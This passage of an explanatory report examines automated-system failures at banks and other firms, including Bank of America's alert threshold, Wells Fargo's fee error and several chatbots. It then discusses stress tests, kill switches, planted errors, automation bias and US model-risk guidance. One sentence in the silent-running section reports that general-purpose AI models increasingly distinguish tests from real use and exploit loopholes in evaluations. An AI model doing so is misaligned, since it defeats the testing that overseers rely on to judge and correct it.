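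Zillow's forecasts were therefore poor, but the decision to rely on them at that scale explains more of the loss. The evidence for this is indirect, and would be stronger if Zillow had published the prices its software suggested alongside the prices it offered, since the difference would show how much managers had added.

### Bank of America's 20-point rule

American banks must report transactions worth $5,000 or more to the government if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transactions have no lawful purpose. On 13 October 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, penalised Bank of America for failing to do this properly. The bank admitted the facts and the violations, which ran from at least January 2018 to July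 2025, in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The case is therefore better established than those of Knight Capital and Two Sigma, which neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The bank's monitoring software, Event Processor, collected alerts about possible money laundering from automated systems and employees who had noticed something odd, according to a related SEC order. It grouped the alerts by customer and scored each group. When a group reached 20 points within 13 months, the software opened a case for an investigator. Nobody reviewed groups that stayed below 20 points, and VinciWorks' *Merrill Lynch fined $7.5m* adds that alerts older than 13 months dropped out without investigation.

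The time limit matters as much as the score. Suppose a customer receives a suspicious payment every month, and each alert is worth one point. After 13 months he has 13 points. In the fourteenth month he gains a point, but the oldest alert expires, so he stays at 13 however long he continues. With a steady flow of alerts, the highest total is

13 × points per month,

so a customer has to collect more than 1.5 points a month to be investigated at all.

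Some alerts were given far too few points. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the FinCEN order, says that the bank's internal tests repeatedly found high-risk factors that scored only one point. If the monthly payment in the example were worth five points instead, the customer would reach 20 in the fourth month.

The bank set some risk factors to zero for certain customers who were exempt from some requirements, so alerts for those factors added no points, however many there were. These factors included cash machine activity and signs of structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to keep each one below a reporting limit.

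Event Processor followed fixed rules. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, although their law firm presents the case as a lesson about AI. They argue that if readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, a system whose reasoning is harder to check is riskier. But the fact that anyone could read the 20-point rule did not get it changed.

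### What the bank's own tests found

Bank of America tested the rule by investigating samples of groups with fewer than 20 points. Among groups just below 20 points, the share that turned out to need a report ranged from 38 to 45 per cent. In some samples the share was higher than among groups that had reached 20 points, so the score sometimes failed even to rank customers correctly.

A bank cannot investigate every alert, and VinciWorks argues that any sensible system will leave some reportable activity below its threshold. The share of groups just below the threshold that need a report helps to show where the threshold should be. If each investigation takes one working day and 2 per cent of those groups need a report, investigators would spend 50 days for each report, and the bank could reasonably leave those groups alone. If 40 per cent need one, investigators would spend two and a half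 days for each report.

FinCEN found that the original threshold rested on "stakeholder judgment", meaning that people at the bank chose it without testing. This is common when no data exist, but the bank kept the threshold until December 2023, even after collecting data. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that, by April 2020 at the latest, analyses had shown that some lower-scoring groups would have led to reports. Merrill Lynch, which belongs to the bank and used the same system, paid the SEC $7.5 million in June 2026 without admitting or denying the findings.

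In 2021 the bank did adjust the points, but it lowered them overall. The people responsible said the aim was "case load reduction" and considered it permissible to lose some reports. For most of the period, the bank had no objective limit on how much reportable activity it was willing to miss, so any loss could count as acceptable.

In 2023 another test exposed gaps in the system, and the head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat it. The second test concluded that Event Processor was "working as intended". Repeating a test is reasonable if the first one contained a mistake. But a bank that repeats only the tests it dislikes will approve more bad systems. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad system 20 per cent of the time. If the bank repeats every failed test once and accepts the second result, the chance of a wrong pass rises to

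0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36 per cent.

That calculation assumes the second tester is as impartial as the first, which is doubtful when a senior executive has just rejected the first result.

The table lists other figures from the regulators' orders, as the two law firms report them.

| What the regulators found | Figure |
|---|---|
| Suspicious activity the system captured but never sent to investigators, 2019–2023 | 18–44 per cent |
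| Investigations prompted by subpoenas, police inquiries and other outside events | more than a third, for several years |
| System alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024 | 200,000 |
| Missed reports found after the bank lowered the threshold | nearly 8,900, covering almost $4 billion |

Managers could have suspected a problem without any special test by looking at the share of investigations that began outside the bank. If the police keep asking about customers the software has not flagged, the software is probably also missing others the police have not noticed.

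These were errors of omission, but automation bias did not necessarily cause them, because an investigator who never receives a file cannot disagree with the software.

### The cost of 750 more investigators

When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it expected the number of investigations to double. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) puts the increase at about 16,000 a month, which the bank estimated would require 750 more employees. Each new employee would then handle about 21 investigations a month, or roughly one each working day.

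If each employee costs $120,000 a year, which is only a guess, the old threshold saved the bank $90 million a year, or $540 million over the six years from January 2018 to December 2023. This is consistent with FinCEN's finding that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

On those figures, keeping the threshold would have been cheaper than hiring staff unless the bank expected at least a 45 per cent chance of a $1.2 billion penalty. Nobody has shown that managers made this calculation. Even without it, they had a reason to avoid hiring, because the salaries would have appeared in the next budget, while the penalty came almost three years after the threshold changed. FinCEN found that management focused on staffing rather than fixing the problem.

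The number of investigators the bank needed thus depended on the threshold, when it should have depended on the amount of suspicious activity. Having too few investigators gives managers a reason to open fewer cases, which then makes the staffing look adequate. In an order of December 2024, the OCC (2024) had criticised both the thresholds for opening cases and the lack of resources for investigating them.

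Revenue also affected decisions about individual customers. Two companies that ran online car auctions received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025, in about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million, or about $3,000 per group on average. Banks must identify people who buy money orders with $3,000 or more in cash, and many of the groups came to just under that amount. The pattern matched a known method of laundering money by buying and exporting cars.

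In 2022, after more than 100 money-laundering cases involving one of these customers, compliance staff recommended closing the customer's accounts. The bank could not work out where the customer's funds came from. The team managing the relationship objected that the customer was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. The monitoring had already produced plenty of cases, so a lower threshold would have made no difference here.

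Lowering the threshold did not solve the wider problem either. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the bank completed few of the important steps after agreeing to the 2024 order, and more than a year later it was still failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators. The OCC also found that compliance staff lacked expertise and that internal auditors had missed long-standing faults.

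### What the penalties mean

FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion and the OCC imposed one of $750 million. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) points out that the bank owes $1.2 billion in total, not $1.95 billion, because FinCEN counts the payment to the OCC towards its own penalty. A separate $11.6 million settlement over sanctions brought the U.S. Treasury's announced total to just over $1.21 billion.

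The bank admitted that it had acted "willfully", which in this area of civil law includes reckless disregard and deliberate blindness. The admission therefore does not mean that anyone knew the conduct was illegal. The bank failed to report almost $4 billion in suspicious transactions to the government, but a suspicious transaction does not prove that a customer committed a crime, and nobody knows how much of the total was criminal money.

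Bank of America told Business Today that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, employed thousands of people to fight financial crime and was "far along" with the remaining work. The bank must now have outsiders review past transactions for suspicious activity it missed, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*.

### Other monitoring systems that missed transactions

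Capital One's monitoring failed because of an untested case rather than a badly chosen threshold. The bank's software used a "cash" code to decide which withdrawals to report to the government, but the software's designers did not apply the code to cash that armoured cars delivered to some cheque-cashing businesses. As a result, FinCEN found, the bank failed to report about 50,000 transactions worth over $16 billion. The bank would have found the error if it had compared the cash that left its vaults with the cash in its reports.

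In 2018 FinCEN found weaknesses in the automated monitoring of foreign currency transfers at UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS. The firm promised to fix them soon but did not, and it then failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion. It also did not tell FinCEN that the problem remained. In 2026 FinCEN announced a second penalty, of $125 million.

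Automation can also drop cases after an alert has been raised. The law firm Willkie (2026) summarises an OCC order against another bank, whose automated system closed a very high percentage of all alerts, including some that a person should have reviewed. Most money laundering alerts are false, so closing most of them is not in itself a fault. But the bank needed to know how many of the closed alerts were real, which it could have estimated by having someone investigate a random sample.

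When an analyst at Bank of America cleared an alert about a payment, the system could automatically release later payments that matched the same criteria. If the analyst was wrong, the system could repeat the mistake without anyone making another decision.

### Wells Fargo's inflated legal fees

Wells Fargo used software to decide whether homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for a loan modification, which reduces the monthly payment so that they can keep the house. The calculation included lawyers' fees for the foreclosure already under way. The software overstated those fees for some customers and so rejected people who should have qualified. This was an ordinary calculation error and didn't involve machine learning.

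A simplified example shows how a small error in fees can disqualify a borrower. Suppose a programme offers a new 40-year loan at 5 per cent interest, but only if the monthly payment is no more than 31 per cent of the borrower's income. A borrower who earns $4,000 a month can pay up to $1,240. She owes $256,000 including the correct fees, so her payment would be about $1,234 and she qualifies. If the software adds $3,000 too much in fees, the payment rises to $1,249, which is $9 over the limit, so the software rejects her and she may lose her house.

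Wells Fargo disclosed the error in its quarterly report of August 2018. It said it had wrongly denied or failed to offer loan modifications to about 625 customers between April 2010 and October 2015, and about 400 of them had lost their homes to foreclosure. It set aside $8 million for compensation, or about $12,800 per customer. Three months later, after a wider review found related errors up to April 2018, the bank raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

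Going by the bank's figures, all of those 545 families should have had the chance to modify their loans. Some might have lost their homes anyway, because borrowers often fall behind again after a modification, but we can't tell how many from the same figures.

The error would barely have shown up in a test of overall accuracy, because it affected only borrowers close enough to a limit for the extra fee to change the outcome. They were a small group among the many people who applied to Wells Fargo for help after the financial crisis. A tester could have found the error by working out a few borderline cases by hand, using the fees the bank was allowed to charge.

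Rejected customers could not check the fee themselves, because they saw the decision but had no reason to know what fee the software had used. The public disclosures do not show whether bank employees could have checked it, so it is unclear whether accepting the refusals was overreliance.

Wells Fargo's delay in disclosing the error is harder to excuse. The bank corrected the calculation in October 2015 but did not tell investors about the error for almost three years. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects customers of US financial firms, said the bank had known about wrongful denials for years before dealing with them. The Bureau said the bank had improperly denied thousands of loan modifications over at least seven years, as part of a $3.7 billion settlement that covered many other practices. That count may include other kinds of error, so it does not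 necessarily contradict the bank's figure of 870.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

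In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said the 45 roles were not redundant and that its assessment had not properly considered everything relevant to the business. It let the affected employees choose to stay, move to another job or leave.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts. If each call takes six minutes, that saves 200 hours a week, the work of five or six full-time employees. The calls would have had to last about 50 minutes each for the bot to replace 45 people working 37.5 hours a week. The bank may have had other grounds for the cuts, such as an expected fall in calls, but 2,000 fewer calls a week could not have justified them alone.

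A correct count of the calls a bot answers can still overstate the saving, because customers may ring back to speak to a person if the bot doesn't solve their problem. The calls left for staff may also be longer, because the bot has taken the easy ones. If so, a bank that plans its staffing on the average length of past calls will have too few people.

The failure in this episode was in deployment, as managers acted on an expected saving before checking it against the phone queues. The mistake was easy to reverse because the bank still had most of the people and could cancel the cuts within weeks. Public accounts do not document a failure of the technology itself. They do not give the bot's error rate or establish whether a language model ran it, and the bank did not say that it had withdrawn the bot.

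### Chatbots that firms withdrew or cut back

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the equivalent of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant. It did not publish the quality measurements or the number of mistakes, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the assistant performed.

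Outside finance, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the argument that he should have checked the linked page, because he had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

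Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot by the definition used here, because he could have found the error by following the link. The tribunal still held the airline responsible, so a customer can make an avoidable mistake without being to blame for it. The tribunal did not determine what kind of software the airline used, so the case should not count as evidence about language models.

Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses, reported in a survey that 69 per cent of financial firms had withdrawn an AI communications agent. The company benefits if firms conclude that their present tools are unreliable and that they need better ones. The figure may still be right, but it counts firms, not agents. Suppose each firm has tried five agents, and each agent has a 20 per cent chance of being withdrawn. Then

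1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

of firms will have withdrawn at least one, even though four out of five agents stayed in use.

Withdrawing an AI agent can also be a good sign. A bank that switches off a chatbot after 50 wrong answers has done better than one that never checks the answers, yet only the first would count as having a problem in the survey. Bank of America, which kept its threshold for years, would likewise have looked better on this kind of measure than a bank that replaced a bad threshold after a month. Judging whether firms deployed their agents too early would require knowing how long each agent was in use, how many customers it misled and whether testing could have found the fault.

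## Which checks catch these failures before they grow large?

An automatic limit on losses or positions is the best protection against a fast failure, because it works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Stress tests and trial runs in which nobody acts on the system's outputs can find other faults before launch. Once the system is in use, a firm can learn what the system misses by investigating cases it did not flag. Experiments support some ways of keeping reviewers alert, but few of those experiments involved bankers.

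### Stress tests

A stress test runs a model on conditions much worse than those it was built for. A bank can use historical data, such as loan applications from the last slump, or invent a crisis. Historical data show how borrowers behaved, but only in past crises. An invented crisis can be worse than any on record, but the test result then depends on the assumptions used to invent it.

A simulated recession must change applicants' incomes and debts and also raise the chance that a borrower with a given income and debt defaults. Ankura's simulated pandemic seems to have left out the second change, since the number of defaults stayed the same.

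A bank can also work backwards from a loss. The bank in the earlier examples earns £300 on a sound loan and loses £9,000 on a bad one, so it breaks even when

300 × (1 − p) = 9,000 × p,

which gives a default rate p of about 3.2 per cent. If the usual rate is 2 per cent, the bank can ask what would raise it by more than half, instead of guessing how severe the next recession will be.

For ordinary software, the extreme condition to test is often a broken part. When the SEC announced its case against Knight, SEC enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. At Knight, a tester could have sent a flagged order to a server with the old code.

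Stress tests miss conditions that nobody thinks of, and testing against the wrong crisis can give false comfort, as a test based on 1998 would have done for share-trading funds before August 2007. The evidence for stress tests comes mostly from past failures that a test would have exposed. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of firms with and without stress tests, because it is easy to name the right test after a failure.

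### Separate scores for rare groups

A bank should score its model separately on rare cases, because an overall score hides errors on them. It could, for example, collect 300 past applications from people with foreign salaries or several employers. If the model gets 180 of them wrong, its true error rate for such applicants is probably between 54 and 66 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to justify sending such applications to a loan officer.

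The bank has only two past cases like the ship's engineer's, so it couldn't rely much on any score. It can still program the system to refer any applicant who differs greatly from everyone in its data to a person. The system also needs a separate test on applicants close to a cutoff, because Wells Fargo's inflated fees changed the result only for applicants in that position.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If the bank tests 40 groups and investigates any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, about two groups will look bad even if the model handles all 40 well. Retesting those groups on new cases is reasonable, provided the bank set that rule before it saw the results. Separate scores also don't reveal failures in a group that nobody thought to define.

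### Silent running

In silent running, a new model receives real cases and records the decisions it would have made, while the existing process makes the actual ones. Suppose a bank handles 3,000 applications in a month, and the model's decisions differ from the officers' on 240. Reviewers can study those 240 closely, along with a small random sample of the rest in case the model and the officers made the same mistake.

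Testing a model on real cases can expose faults that prepared test data hides, such as a data feed that delivers incomes in the wrong currency. It may also be a fairer test of language models, because real cases should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

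Silent running cannot show what happens when people act on the model's output. Zillow could have compared silent price estimates with later sales, but it would not have learned which owners would accept its offers. A silent trading model places no trades, so the test cannot show how its trades would move prices. If the officers never see the model's recommendations, the bank cannot learn whether they would rely on those recommendations too much.

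The results cover only the months in which the model ran, and some are never known. If an officer refused someone whom the model would have approved, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. The bank can estimate how many refused applicants would repay by lending to a random sample of them, but if it lends to 100 and 20 default, it loses £156,000.

### Staged release

A staged release uses the model for real decisions, so it can show how customers and staff respond. The bank should choose the first cases at random, because good results on the easiest applications would be weak evidence of how the model handles the others.

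Starting the model on a small share of cases limits the damage but delays the discovery of rare failures. By the rule of three, the bank needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 1,000. If it receives 100,000 applications a year and the model handles one in fifty, reaching 3,000 takes 18 months. At one in ten, it would take less than four months but put five times as many customers at risk at any moment.

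Some faults appear only when a system is large. A fund that trades a few thousand shares can sell them without moving the price, and Zillow could have resold 100 overpriced houses far more easily than 9,800. After a small stage succeeds, the next should therefore be a medium one instead of a full launch. Each stage also needs to handle real cases, which Knight's gradual installation appears not to have done.

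### Limits and the cost of each minute

When a system starts losing money at a steady rate, the damage is roughly

loss per minute × minutes until it stops.

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes of trading, or about $10 million a minute. Those minutes include the time it took to detect the problem and stop the system. At that average rate, a $5 million loss limit would have tripped after about 30 seconds.

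| Time until trading stops | Approximate loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | $5 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

After senior staff noticed the unexplained positions, technicians spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. A rule to disconnect the router before looking for the cause could have prevented most of the loss.

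The 30-second figure is slightly too low, because a loss limit can respond only to losses the firm's systems detect, and part of Knight's loss appeared only when it sold the shares. A position limit would have reacted sooner. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so its existing $2 million limit would have tripped in about a second if Knight had connected it to the router.

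A position limit also has to count unfilled orders. Suppose a system has bought $4 million of shares and has unfilled orders to buy another $20 million. It appears to be within a $5 million limit, but it could soon own $24 million. The SEC found that the position limits for some of Knight's trading groups left out such orders.

Slow failures take longer to detect than to stop. Suppose a faulty loan model approves 20 bad loans each working day that the old process would have refused, and the bank loses £9,000 on each, or £180,000 a day. If the bank waits a year for defaults to prove the fault, it loses £45 million. If it notices after 40 working days, it loses about £7 million. A kill switch that stops the model in a second instead of a day saves only £180,000.

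A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but allows larger losses. Suppose the bank normally approves 500 loans a day, with a standard deviation of 50. If approvals follow a bell curve, a limit of 600 will stop sound lending on about six of 250 working days. A limit of 650 will do so about once in three years, but it lets through 50 more loans on a day when the model has failed. Real approvals don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the bank should check both limits against its own records.

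Companies need a plan for what happens after they use a kill switch. Switching off a fraud detector leaves customers unprotected unless the old detector is ready to take over. Stopping a system that buys assets still leaves the company holding what it has already bought, as happened at JPMorgan and Zillow.

### Monitoring for shift

To check whether their applicants have changed, many lenders use the population stability index, which divides applicants into bands and adds up

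(share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

for every band. Suppose the original data contained 20 per cent low earners, 60 per cent middle earners and 20 per cent high earners, and the shares are now 35, 50 and 15. The three terms are 0.084, 0.018 and 0.014, which add up to about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a result above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

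This index misses changes in who repays, but the bank can detect them by tracking early missed payments. If 20 of every 2,000 new borrowers usually miss their first payment each month, chance alone will rarely push the number above 30, so a month with 40 is a strong warning. It comes long before the bank could confirm the defaults, though a payment holiday would hide this signal too.

Monitoring more things creates more false alarms. If the bank tracks 100 measures every week and each has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, staff will investigate about five false alarms a week. They may then stop reading the alerts, which would make real warnings as useless as Knight's 97 emails. It helps to track fewer measures and to name a person who must respond to each one's alerts.

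### Investigating what the system did not flag

The only direct way to count errors of omission is to investigate a sample of the cases the system did not flag. Police inquiries and customer complaints reveal some of these errors, but not what share of the total they represent.

Suppose a bank's crime monitor leaves a million customers unflagged. Investigators examine 1,000 of them at random and find four whom the bank should have reported. The best estimate is 4,000 missed customers, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 10,000. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more of the investigators' time.

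Banks often sample only the cases just below the threshold for an alert, where missed cases are more likely. This helps them decide whether to lower the threshold, but it does not tell them how many cases they missed in total. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank shows how informative such a sample can be. The bank used a commercial system that applied rules to its transaction data, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the busiest rules. Between 2007 and 2012 it tested the caps by investigating samples of transactions just beyond them. In the year to November 2011, on average, 50 per cent of the transactions it examined led to a report to the government.

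Some employees wanted to raise the number of alerts, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps because they allowed it to employ fewer people. It had only 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. The following year, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned the caps, and the chief compliance officer removed the references. A later review, mostly of six-month periods, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. The tests had found the problem, but the people who received the results had a reason to ignore them. Bank of America's managers likewise kept their threshold for years after tests had shown its faults.

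Samples from just below a threshold also miss cases that disappear for other reasons. At U.S. Bank, an account that had produced an alert could not produce another from the same kind of rule for 90 days. A review of three rules estimated that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. The bank's monitoring system also never received some transfers that non-customers made through an outside money transmitter. When the bank examined six months of transfers through that company, it found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions it had failed to detect. To find such gaps, a bank has to sample from its full payment records, because the monitoring system's records leave out transactions it never received.

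### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a loan officer has to record her own decision before seeing the model's, she has to read the file first. The bank also gets a record of each time she changes her mind, which it needs for the stricter count of overreliance.

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in an experiment with 199 people. They asked some participants to decide first, made others wait for the AI's advice and showed it to others only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so bank staff might look for ways around them.

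Deciding first does not fully protect people from bad advice. The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price wrote down their own figure before consulting ChatGPT, and they still became more optimistic afterwards. The method also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the officer must assess every file in full. A bank could require it for large loans and a random share of the others.

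*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations of an AI's output increased overreliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A loan officer can find a mistake in "£4,200 a month, from the March payslip" in seconds, but "strong income" gives her nothing to check.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

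*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a prompt reminding doctors to check AI recommendations. The 72 doctors, all trained to use AI, assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

The method combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test with a rating for each recommendation. The rating, shown as a number and a traffic light, averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who received both scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points (p = 0.016), so the benefit could be very small or quite large.

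The trial is good evidence that the combination helped these doctors, but it cannot show which part worked. The traffic light also gave them new information. They may have thought harder about the red cases, or trusted three other models instead of the first. In the second case, they would still be exposed to any mistake that all the models share. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been through a journal's review.

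A warning light is also much easier to trust when half of the advice is wrong. Suppose it turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 recommendations.

| | Half of advice wrong | 5 per cent of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights on wrong advice | 400 | 40 |
| Red lights on right advice | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89 per cent | 30 per cent |

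In ordinary use, then, most red lights would be false alarms, and staff might learn to ignore them.

When firms let one AI check another, a false all-clear can do more harm than a false alarm. Liu and Gao asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code, and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of them false. When the notes wrongly listed a safety check in the code, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to check them. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. When the notes were falsely reassuring, having one model verify each note in a separate step raised its accuracy by 12 points. Another model given the same step gained only about half as much, which was not statistically significant. A bank that uses AI to review alerts should therefore check its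 "all clear" results at least as carefully as its warnings.

### Planted errors

A manager can measure overreliance by slipping known errors into the officers' work and counting how many they catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

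A bank would plant errors much less often. If an officer reviews 50 files a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, she will see about 60 in six months. If she catches 42, her true detection rate is probably between 58 and 82 per cent. That range is too wide to rank her against a colleague, but it would show that the bank cannot count on human review to catch nearly everything.

The bank must remove each planted error before any money goes out, and officers may resent the tests. They may also get good at spotting planted errors while missing others, since people can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. Language models make scoring harder because their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out.

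### Time to review

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, according to which people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues suggest that its effect may depend on the task. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit, for instance, did not make people follow wrong advice more often. More time therefore does not guarantee better review, but an officer still needs enough time to open a payslip and compare it with a form.

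Suppose an officer has 420 minutes a day for 84 applications, or five minutes each. If the bank lets the model decide 60 routine applications by itself, she has more than 17 minutes for each of the other 24. To catch mistakes on the routine applications, the bank could also give her four of those 60, chosen at random, without telling her which they are or what the model decided. She would still have 15 minutes for each application.

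## What do financial regulators require?

American regulators advise large banks to test their models before use and monitor them afterwards, but they do not criticise a bank merely for departing from that advice. A binding rule requires brokers that send orders to American exchanges to have automatic controls. British regulators mostly apply general duties to AI. The European Union has passed specific duties for AI that scores borrowers, but these do not apply until 2 December 2027.

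### The American guidance of 2011

For 15 years, American banks used *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly. It set out what supervisors expected, but it was not law.

Before a bank used a model, the developers were supposed to state its purpose and test it in many market conditions, including "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations". They were also to try extreme inputs to find out where the model stopped working. People with no stake in the result were then supposed to validate the model. If they found serious faults, the bank was not to use it except under tight constraints. The same standards applied to models bought from suppliers.

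After launch, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year and compare its forecasts with what happened. They were supposed to let only approved people change the code and to log every change. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also wanted banks to analyse cases in which staff overrode a model, which would show whether the overrides reduced errors. If they consistently did, the model probably needed rebuilding.

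The two agencies also warned banks that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and that spreadsheets are particularly prone to model risk. Less than ten months later, JPMorgan approved a value-at-risk model that ran on spreadsheets and produced results that benefited its users.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. It keeps the main structure, in which banks normally validate a model before first using it, monitor it afterwards and give people who challenge it enough influence to get it changed. But the agencies dropped or loosened several specific instructions.

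| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | Test unusual scenarios and extreme inputs | Not mentioned |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Staff overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |
| Serious faults found in validation | Do not use the model, or only under tight constraints | Consider whether to correct it |
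| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is excluded |

The first row of the table matters most for rare conditions. The new guidance suggests testing a model on data from a different period, but a bank that built its model on five good years of data could do that with a sixth good year, which wouldn't show how the model performs in a bad one.

The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never tested its loan model on a recession would therefore have to argue that the omission was unsafe, rather than just cite the guidance.

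The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is relevant to smaller banks mainly if they use unusually many or complex models. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it probably would not cover Bank of America's 20-point rule or Wells Fargo's fee calculation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. Banks are still legally required to report suspicious transactions.

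Generative AI and AI agents are outside the guidance too, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Bankers disagreed about this exclusion. In American Banker, the opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that banks would have to sort out the risks of AI agents themselves, while another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks had to manage those risks anyway. The agencies tell banks in a footnote to choose suitable controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover, which supports the second view.

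### A promised request and a framework for examiners

In April the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, to be issued "in the near future". Such a request imposes no rules, but the law firm Goodwin took it as a sign that formal guidance would follow (*OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon*, 2026). In June, The Daily Record (2026) described the request as still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by mid-November.

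The FDIC has separately asked for views on how it examines banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A lack of earlier consultation does not explain the delay, since Reg Report's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021) shows that five federal agencies asked firms about their use of AI, and their controls over it, in March 2021.

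The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework that helps its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents. It calls them "super intelligence", which is now the US government's term for AI in general and doesn't mean the systems are cleverer than people. Its main principle is that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes.

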